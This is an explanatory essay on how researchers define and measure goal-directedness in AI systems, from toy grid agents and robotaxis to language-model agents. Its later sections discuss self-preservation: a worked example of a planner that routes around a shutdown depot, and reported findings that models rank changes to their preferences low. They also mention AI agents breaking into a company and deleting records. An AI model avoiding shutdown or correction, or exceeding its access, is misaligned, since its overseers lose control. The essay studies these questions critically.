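The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The device hypothesis is that its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. Those two inputs have 24 possible combinations, and there are more than 100 trillion ways to assign a next move to every combination.

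When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device hypothesis by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favored the agent hypothesis by about 900 to one. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds favored the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to one. The balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it even by a poor route was strong evidence of an agent. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path better than a desire to avoid walls.

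The result of such a test can depend heavily on what the agent hypothesis assumes. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. If agents could not change their goals, the device hypothesis explained this much better. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent hypothesis was easily the better explanation. A robotaxi whose passenger picks a new destination halfway would cause the same problem.

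The method also explains why a thermostat is a hard case. "If the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short, so neither description has much advantage. Orseau and colleagues contrast this with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well even without searching ahead. It is a device in the sense that it only responds to the position on the board, but describing it that way takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. An end-to-end driving network is similar in this respect. A goal can therefore be the better description of a network even if the network only maps inputs to outputs.

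Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity argument is a problem here, because a description of an agent can always be turned into a description of a device by adding a small fixed amount to its length. Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest counting the time needed to run a description as well as its length. The extra computation would then count against a device that works out its moves by simulating an agent. This makes the comparison more useful, but counting time is the observer's choice, and the behaviour alone does not require it.

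### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that such a comparison considers only what a system actually does. They give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged by its effect, the rock is perfect for stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

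"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, so it does best to go right. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its earlier choice depended on where the cheese was. If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse should also switch to choosing left.

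The test also identifies the system's goal. The experimenter removes an outcome's effects and checks whether the system still adapts to changes in how that outcome comes about. If the car stops hurrying when the train is cancelled, its arrival time mattered only because of the train. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, such as that the system chooses the best policy available and doesn't switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real drivers and software satisfy such assumptions only roughly.

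A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

They apply the same reasoning to networks trained by reinforcement learning, so the test for a driving network has to cover its training. Suppose engineers change the simulator so that turning the steering wheel left takes the car to the right. If they run the training again, they will get a network that steers the other way and still stays on the road, so the training process together with the network passes the test. If they make the same change to a finished car, the network will go on steering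 as before and the car will leave the road, because nothing in the network changes after training. By this definition, the training process is an agent, but the finished network generally is not.

A layered car would handle reversed steering better if engineers also corrected its planner, which predicts where each steering movement will take the car. With corrected predictions, the planner would choose the opposite movements without retraining or any change to its objectives. An end-to-end network may have no separate place to enter that correction.

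The finished network still responds to many changes on the road. If the router instructs the car to take the next exit because the police have closed this one, it takes the next exit. Whether this counts as passing depends on how we describe the closure. If we count the router's instruction as an input to the network, then the network is following the same policy with a different input. If we treat the closure as a change in where the exit lane leads, then the car as a whole has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions. MacDermott and colleagues make a general version of this criticism. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the analyst to label some quantities as mechanisms, and it can find an agent in one model of a situation but not in another model of the same situation.

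The test sets a higher standard than the minimal sense of "goal". A driving network can bring about the same outcome on many roads, even if it could not cope with reversed steering. Human drivers would also do badly with reversed steering at first, but they could learn during the trip, and a warning would help. The finished network's failure shows that it cannot revise how it reaches the destination when the basic effects of its actions change.

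Kenton and colleagues also give some support to the view that the car's goals belong to its makers. They say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But this process includes the training software as well as the engineers, and in the coin game it produced a goal that none of the engineers wanted.

None of these tests checks whether the system feels anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition based on the one by Kenton and colleagues and calls it *functional* rather than *phenomenal*, meaning it concerns what a system does, not what its experience is like.

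### Is the measurement objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argue that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments are about MEG, so readers can check them against its formula and theorems.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin by removing the cheese from the mouse's maze. No route now leads to cheese, so a mouse looking for it can do no better than one wandering at random. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this theorem in a footnote and reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty maze, so all behaviours are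 equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

Every behaviour does get the same score, but that does not make the measure permissive, because it is the score MEG gives to random choice. If every student in a class scores zero on an exam, they all share the top mark, but we would not say that they all know the subject equally well.

The empty maze does show that MEG can miss a goal. The robotaxi that sets off for a demolished station scores zero for bringing the passenger to the station, because nothing it does can achieve that, but it would score high for reaching the station's coordinates. To find the goal, an observer has to describe it in terms of something the car can still affect.

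Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suggest that the theorem may not apply here, because a modeller could say that the mouse's choices lead to different states that happen to be equally good. But MEG is zero however the modeller draws the diagram. If every choice leads to the same expected score, the least committed prediction is a coin toss, which is no better than the baseline, also a coin toss. For the same reason, a fork gives no evidence about a car's destination if both roads rejoin before the station and take equally long.

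The problem of how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. A car that stops at the north entrance of the station may have the goal of reaching the station, the north entrance, or the north entrance before nine o'clock. All of these goals fit the trip equally well, and one can always add another condition.

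Experiments can rule out many candidate goals. If the city closes the north entrance and the car goes to the south one, its goal was not specifically to reach the north entrance. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment removes every ambiguity, and MEG does not provide a neutral way to choose among the goals that remain. In the grid with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues also used the measure to search for the goal that best predicted the program's behavior. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when they enlarged the target area, because the program always went to the nearest squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. MEG can therefore score a more specific goal above the one the researchers set.

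People's goals can also be real without being fully specified. A passenger who says "the station, please" may not have an entrance in mind until the driver asks. Likewise, we can say that the car is directed towards the station, but that nothing about it determines whether arriving before nine o'clock is part of the goal. If the car never treats nine o'clock differently from any other time, there is little more to discover about whether its goal includes that deadline.

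Another difficulty arises when several agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, where they choose at the same time and each can observe the other's decision. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Because each decision depends on the other, the diagram contains a loop, and the standard method of calculating probabilities no longer works. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

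This problem arises whenever two cars are heading for the same gap in traffic. If a robotaxi creeps forward, it may be trying to make the other driver give way, or it may have misjudged the distance. An engineer can often remove the loop by laying the decisions out in time, because each driver reacts to what the other did a moment earlier. She can also specify how the other driver behaves and measure the robotaxi against that. This makes a calculation possible, but the result will apply only to drivers who behave that way. This limit does not show that the car has no goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

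They conclude more generally that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. The same is true of speed in physics, which suggests that one can accept much of the criticism and still measure goal-directedness. A car may be doing 60 mph relative to the road and 0 mph relative to its passenger, but two police officers using the same frame should agree on its speed. Similarly, once observers agree on a candidate goal, a set of options and a set of trips, MEG gives them all the same number.

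The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has an equivalent rule for goals. An observer who chose a bad frame could calculate correctly and still report a very misleading number. Calling a car "highly goal-directed" therefore means little unless the observer specifies the goal, the alternative used for comparison, and the conditions.

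### What behaviour leaves out

A car can fail to reach its destination because it has a different goal, because it believes something false, or because it is a poor driver. The behavioural measures cannot always separate these causes. Rajcic and Søgaard describe how Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to account for poor ability by first testing what a system can do and then calculating the best results it could achieve with those abilities. A system that does worse than this may not be fully using its abilities.

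Bellot and colleagues (2025) have proved limits on what one can learn about a system's goals by watching it, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). One limit arises because the system's internal model of the world can be wrong. Suppose a robotaxi's map wrongly shows a closed bridge as open. The car drives to the bridge, stops and turns back. If we don't know about the map error, we might conclude that its goal was to reach the bridge. Even a perfect record of the car's movements wouldn't settle the question, because they depend on both its destination and its map.

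The other limit is that a system may behave differently in conditions we have not observed. Two cars may drive identically in every city where we have tested them but head for different places in a new one. This is the danger of goal misgeneralisation, and no calculation on the old trips can rule it out. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG has this weakness and suggest also computing MEG on altered versions of the environment.

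Arghal and colleagues also mention a more encouraging result by Amin and Singh (2016). An observer who can design new environments and test the system in them can in principle identify its goal. This requires that the system see everything relevant and always choose the best action, equally well in every new environment. No car on the road meets these conditions. The result needs such strong assumptions for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

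### Looking for goals inside a network

Researchers can look inside a system to find out what it takes the world to be like. They often do this with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while handling an input. If a probe can detect from these numbers that a cyclist is on the left, the network contains that information in some form.

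Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness by comparing two ways of arriving at a policy. One is to pick a reward at random and work out a nearly optimal policy for it. The other is to pick a policy at random. They consider a policy more goal-directed the more likely the first method is to produce it, relative to the second. In small artificial worlds, a classifier learned to tell the two sorts of policy apart. The most useful clue was how often the policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more often.

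Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned versions of a language model, Llama-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some versions received feedback on every word or part of a word in an answer, and others on only one or ten of these. They treat the sparser feedback as closer to training for a distant goal. A classifier trained on the models' activations could distinguish the versions, and it also worked on models trained on a different set of problems. The kind of feedback therefore leaves a trace in the activations. But this trace is evidence about goals only if sparser feedback makes a model more goal-directed, which the experiment assumes.

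Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have any recognisable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two tasks, both of which involved separating two clouds of points. They then trained a probe to identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The probe did no better than chance, and neither did a more flexible one. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can do the same task in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

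The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Sorting points into two groups is a task, but these networks did not act on anything or steer towards an outcome, so it is unclear why they should contain goals. The weights also presumably contained information about the tasks, because they determine how a network sorts points. One could have tested each network on points from both tasks to see which set it sorted correctly. The result shows that those probes could not identify the task from those weights, which is a useful warning to anyone hoping to find a goal by scanning a network's weights.

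Rajcic and Søgaard make a better case with an example from biology, a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) of mice that had learned a series of tasks with the same structure. Activity in the mice's brains tracked how far the animal had got through a task, whatever the goal was. A driving network might similarly track how far it is through a junction without containing anything that represents the far side. A search for a stored goal would then find nothing, even though the car reliably gets across.

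### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues combined both approaches in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and chose one move at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes. For each combination, they made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

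The researchers measured what share of the model's moves lay on a shortest path. It was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and it fell from 100% with no internal walls to 66.6% in full mazes. The researchers then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on an accidental habit, such as moving right because the goal was usually there. The program in the coin game had learned that kind of shortcut.

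In another version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% took it towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

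Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. The result resembles the chest game, in which a program kept collecting keys it could not use. But it is hard to say whether the language model had a second goal of collecting keys. The instructions explained what the key was, so the model may sometimes have wrongly judged that it would need one, and we cannot tell a useless goal from a false belief about what is useful by behaviour alone.

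The researchers therefore trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes classified each square as a wall, an open square, the model's position or the goal. The best type of probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on grids of 11 by 11. The reconstructed maps usually marked the goal correctly, but they also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the goal's most likely position according to the probes was on average less than two squares from its true position.

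These maps offer a way around the first of Bellot and colleagues' limits, because researchers can check whether a wrong move would have been right on the model's own map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were. This suggests that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. The figure needs caution because two of the four possible moves on an open floor often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a slightly inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also agreed with the true grid at least as well as with the single most likely reconstructed map.

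Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans. They trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, because if it had produced them one by one, it could have used the early moves to guess the later ones, and the plan might have come from the decoder rather than the model. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time just before the model began its written reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Longer plans were much harder to read. The decoder got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning and in fewer afterwards.

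Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain something about the route ahead. But the decoder could have beaten chance partly by learning which sequences are common, since sensible routes often repeat the same move. The model seems to have represented its route roughly and its next step more clearly. The accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the whole grid to choosing its next move.

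A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To check, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. If the model used the map found by the probes to choose its moves, changing the map should have changed them. But the moves stayed the same when the researchers changed only one layer at the places where the probes had found the map. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at the symbols for the grid or just before the answer. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and say that the causal link has not yet been established.

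Arghal and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2023) on a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board that causally affected its predictions. Arghal and colleagues also cite Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) for signs that game-playing networks with other designs can work out some of their moves in advance without a planner written by engineers.

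### How one could test a driving network

Such methods could help to show whether an end-to-end network, when the car reaches a stopped van, compares something like scores for the possible paths or follows a learned habit. Researchers could start by looking inside the network for the two or three paths open to the car at that point. Looking there for the station would be a mistake, because the router stores the destination.

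An engineer could train a probe to detect from the activations whether the oncoming lane is clear. She could then change the activations to represent the lane as occupied, without changing the camera image. If the car then waits, its choice depends on that information. But this test can't distinguish a comparison from a learned habit, since a car following the rule "pull out if the lane is clear" would also wait.

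To tell whether the network compares outcomes or only has a separate habit for each obstacle, a researcher would need to look for information about the option the car doesn't take. A network that compares waiting with crossing the line should contain information about what each would lead to, even on trips when it only crosses. Raising only the network's predicted delay for waiting should then make the car pull out more readily. She could repeat this with a parked lorry, a fallen tree and a road the network had never seen. If the same internal change shifted the choice in the same direction each time, the habit explanation would be hard to defend.

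## Does the case of the car carry over to general-purpose AI systems?

A driving network does one job, but people use the same *language model*, a network that produces text, to write essays, fix software and plan holidays. Most companies now use the term AI *agent* for a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can take an action such as searching a website, read the result and choose its next action. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that there is no agreed definition. OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently on someone's behalf, which a robotaxi also does. Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

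Suppose a woman has to attend a conference in another city next month. A robotaxi can take her to the station, and an AI agent can arrange the whole journey.

| | Robotaxi | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The passenger picks a destination; the company has fixed the rest | The user writes instructions; the company adds its own and trains in general habits |
| When | At the start of the trip, with changes allowed | At the start of the task, with changes allowed |
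| How long it lasts | Until arrival or a new destination | As long as the instructions stay in the text the model receives |
| How far ahead the system plans | Seconds for the planner, the whole trip for the router | From the next step to several weeks, if the model writes out a plan |
| Opposite goals on request | Two cars can drive in opposite directions, but no passenger can order a dangerous ride | One copy can bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller |

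Engineers set a self-driving car's objectives and constraints long before a passenger enters the destination. The user of a general-purpose AI agent can set many of these herself. For example, "never spend more than £200" is a constraint, and "morning trains if possible" is a secondary objective.

A language model that will argue for either side, as in the last row, can still have a goal in each conversation. The same software drives one robotaxi north to the airport and another south to the station, and each car has a destination for its trip. Similarly, an agent can have the goal of getting a low price during one negotiation even if the underlying model has no view about prices. Whether a model also has goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next is a separate question, and the evidence on it is much weaker.

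### Predicting text and earning reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, but this does not show that the finished model has the goal of predicting text. When the model writes an itinerary for a conference, there is no recorded text to predict, and nothing scores its accuracy. A system that aimed at accurate prediction would do well to make every conversation easy to predict, for example by repeating one word forever, but a model asked for an itinerary normally writes one.

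In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that these scores follow the combined preferences of hired raters, not the attitudes of the chatbot's current user. Like the formula that trains an end-to-end car, the reward model usually plays no part after training.

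As the coin game showed, a system can learn to pursue something other than what earned it rewards. A language model could in principle learn to seek high scores for their own sake, if it could work out during training what would earn them. Somebody would have to test the particular model to establish that it had done so, because the use of rewards in training would not be enough to show it.

Training on text, unlike training on driving, teaches a model to imitate writers with all sorts of aims. To continue the text well, it has to be able to write as a miser, a salesman or a saint would. Some researchers therefore describe a language model as many possible characters rather than one. On this view, instructions and later training select a character, and any lasting goals belong to that character, not to the model as a whole.

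### Ability and effort

Most of the formal measures in the last section mix an agent's ability with its effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

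Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, and the model would average 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If it actually averages 17 cm, it gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random picking, so it scores 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

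To find out what a model's abilities allow, the researchers tested it on each part of the job separately and then simulated how well it would do if it performed every part equally well in the whole job. They used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- Build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool that gives a slightly different answer each time.
- Divide all the blocks, whose heights are known, into two towers as equal as possible.
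- Do the same, but also build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but no model clearly used its full abilities on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower from the single readings.

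The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also kept roughly that order in a further test of how readily a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable feature of a model across tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to its full ability.

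The result does not seem to be due only to language models becoming less accurate in longer conversations. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the job themselves. It is harder to rule out that developers trained the models to keep their answers short. If they did, a model that measures each block once may be balancing the height of the tower against brevity, much as a planner balances crash risk against delay. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the goal in the instructions and none that came from training, so a model could score low because it pursues one goal weakly or because it pursues two competently.

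The models tested are also old now, and the study excluded models that reason at length before acting because they often made up the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues have since studied a reasoning model in a grid, but they did not measure effort in this way.

### Lasting preferences

The best-known evidence that language models have values of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

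They then looked for a set of scores, or *utilities*, that would account for the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. If two outcomes are one point apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

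These scores were better at predicting answers the researchers had held back when the model was larger. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed such a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

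Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

A model that ranks one fixed list of outcomes consistently may not be consistent about outcomes outside that list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making the options better or worse. If a model chooses a new library for a town over a new bus route, it should also choose a new library with longer opening hours over the same bus route. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions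 with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, and the middle-sized model did best. This contradicts the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. However, a model fails the test if there is one small dip anywhere among the seven versions, so the pass rate can make it look less coherent than it mostly is. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, even though it has shown no sensitivity to the improvements.

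A more basic doubt is whether these rankings affect anything besides the answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the ranking exercise with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The rankings were again orderly and predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The researchers then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations. In one version, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked highly if its entry won. In the other, the sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without being told which version each came from.

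The entries with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could write better, though, since adding a plea to make a real effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28.

The models may have ignored the prize, or the text may have given no sign that anybody would really pay it. But descriptions of consequences can change a model's work. When the prize was something harmful, the entries got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no prize. The researchers had picked the kind of harmful causes that developers train models to avoid, so this aversion may be the nearest thing in the experiment to a standing objective.

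If a goal is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about, a ranking that leaves behaviour unchanged isn't a goal. Suppose a robotaxi's screen ranked the city's stations in a sensible order of preference, but the car drove equally well to all of them. We would learn what the screen displays, but nothing about the car's goals. Other work also suggests that stated preferences can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that what models claim to prefer often differs from what they do. Some models may still have lasting goals, which could affect their choices of action even if they don't affect the quality of an essay, but a questionnaire is poor evidence for such goals.

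### What a chatbot can want

Philosophers who follow Dennett can use these experiments to judge whether a system has beliefs and desires. On their view, *interpretationism*, it has them if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss language models in these terms and stress that the view does not require consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents built on language models have beliefs and desires according to every viable version of interpretationism, and also according to theories that identify desires with dispositions to act.

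A critic may object that a thermometer would then have goals too. *AI Wellbeing* gives Dennett's answer that a system has goals only if the intentional stance explains it better than the physical or design stance does. This condition also limits which goals we can attribute to a chatbot. The goal of writing a good essay explains why its essay suits the topic and improves after encouragement. A desire for people of a certain nationality to survive would explain its answers to a questionnaire, but would also predict an effort that Zhou and Ackerman did not find.

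Other philosophers require more than a good explanation of behaviour before they attribute goals to a system. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether a language model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act. An agent could have stable dispositions for the task in its instructions but for almost nothing else. The question of what "the model" wants may therefore have no single answer unless it specifies a task.

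### Staying switched on

A system with a goal may also acquire subgoals that nobody specified. Omohundro, whose claim about chess programs Broersen disputed, argued that a carelessly designed chess robot would also resist being switched off "because of the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". In the usual form of the idea, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, some subgoals, such as surviving, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Clark (2026), who quotes both in *The Veto Variable*, emphasises that the argument requires a system to be goal-directed and competent, but not sentient or malicious.

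The planner in a robotaxi is goal-directed in most of the senses discussed so far, but it has no such subgoal. It compares paths that last a few seconds. If the company plans to switch the car off in ten minutes, no path's score changes, so the plan can't affect which path the planner chooses. Even a switch-off two seconds away would affect the choice only if the planner could predict it and some manoeuvre would prevent it.

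The software could instead plan the whole trip, with a score of 100 for arriving, minus 1 for each minute on the way, or 0 if the car never arrives. The direct road takes 20 minutes and passes a depot where staff switch off half of all passing cars for inspection. A detour takes 30 minutes. If the software has no information about the inspections, it calculates 80 points for the direct road and 70 for the detour, and takes the direct road, so a longer planning horizon alone does not make the car avoid the depot.

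Once the car's map includes the inspections, the direct road is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 points. The detour is still worth 70, so the car takes it. Nobody wrote a rule about avoiding being switched off, and the car would stop avoiding the depot if the inspections ended, so avoiding the depot is a subgoal in the ordinary sense.

Changing the scoring can remove this incentive. If a trip that staff interrupt earns the same 80 points as a completed one, the direct road is worth 80 and the car takes it. If an interrupted trip earns 90, the direct road is worth 85, and the car has a reason to seek out depots. A designer who wants the car to be indifferent to inspections has to set the score for interrupted trips correctly or add a constraint that stops the software from considering inspections when it chooses a route.

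More knowledge can also reverse the result. Suppose half of all cars have failing brakes, staff stop only those cars, and any of them that isn't stopped will crash and lose 1,000 points. The detour is then worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −465, while the direct road is worth 40 because the inspection prevents the crash. Clark similarly notes that an agent that is unsure whether it has the right objective can have a reason to let people overrule it. His argument applies to agents that treat their objective as settled.

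An agent built on a language model meets several of these conditions more easily than a planner does. Its task can last for days. It has learned from text that computers have off switches and that people cancel projects, and it may have tools that affect whether it keeps running. But it usually has no written formula that gives 0 points for an interrupted task, and its instructions may include stopping when the user asks. Researchers have to find out for each system whether the prospect of being switched off makes it less likely to choose a course of action. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rank changes to their preferences low, but this does not answer the question, since they do not claim that present models actively resist such changes.

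The general argument is also weaker than it can sound. Clark describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. "Most" here means most of the reward functions one could write down, but developers do not choose among them at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that even random goals would produce only a bias towards some subgoals, and he thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent would choose to promote its own survival. Clark accepts that one cannot predict an incentive's strength from an argument about its direction.

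### What alignment arguments need

Investigators already attribute goals to AI agents after something has gone wrong. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, named a motive in its August 2026 report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a finding rests on records of what the agents did and wrote, and it is stronger if the motive also explains steps that would make no sense under a rival explanation.

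Such a finding matters for safety if it helps to predict what the same system will do elsewhere. Alignment arguments use a system's goals to predict its behavior in situations nobody has tested. This requires the goals to be stable, although, as Tegmark and Russell both argued, it doesn't require the system to have experiences. Knowing that an agent pursues whatever outcome its instructions describe helps to predict its behavior, but gives no reason to expect it to protect one outcome against every later instruction. To do that, the agent would need a goal that persists when its instructions change, and the evidence from questionnaires doesn't show that any goal does.

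Critics therefore reply that loose talk of goals exaggerates how coherent these systems are. People hear that a model "values" its own wellbeing and imagine a single ranking that guides everything it does, when the ranking may not affect how well it writes an essay. Critics think such talk also exaggerates the danger, because a system without a lasting aim has no reason to hide anything from its makers or to stay switched on. Everitt and colleagues, who built a measure of goal-directedness, mention that language models may not be best understood as agents.

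The first half of this reply is well supported for the models researchers have tested, but the second half doesn't follow from it. Ajayi and colleagues treat incoherence as itself a safety problem, because nobody can rely on a system when its choice in one case is little help in predicting its choice in the next. Harm also doesn't require a lasting goal. An agent that competently follows a badly worded instruction for one afternoon can delete a company's records, even if the same model would have guarded them if asked.
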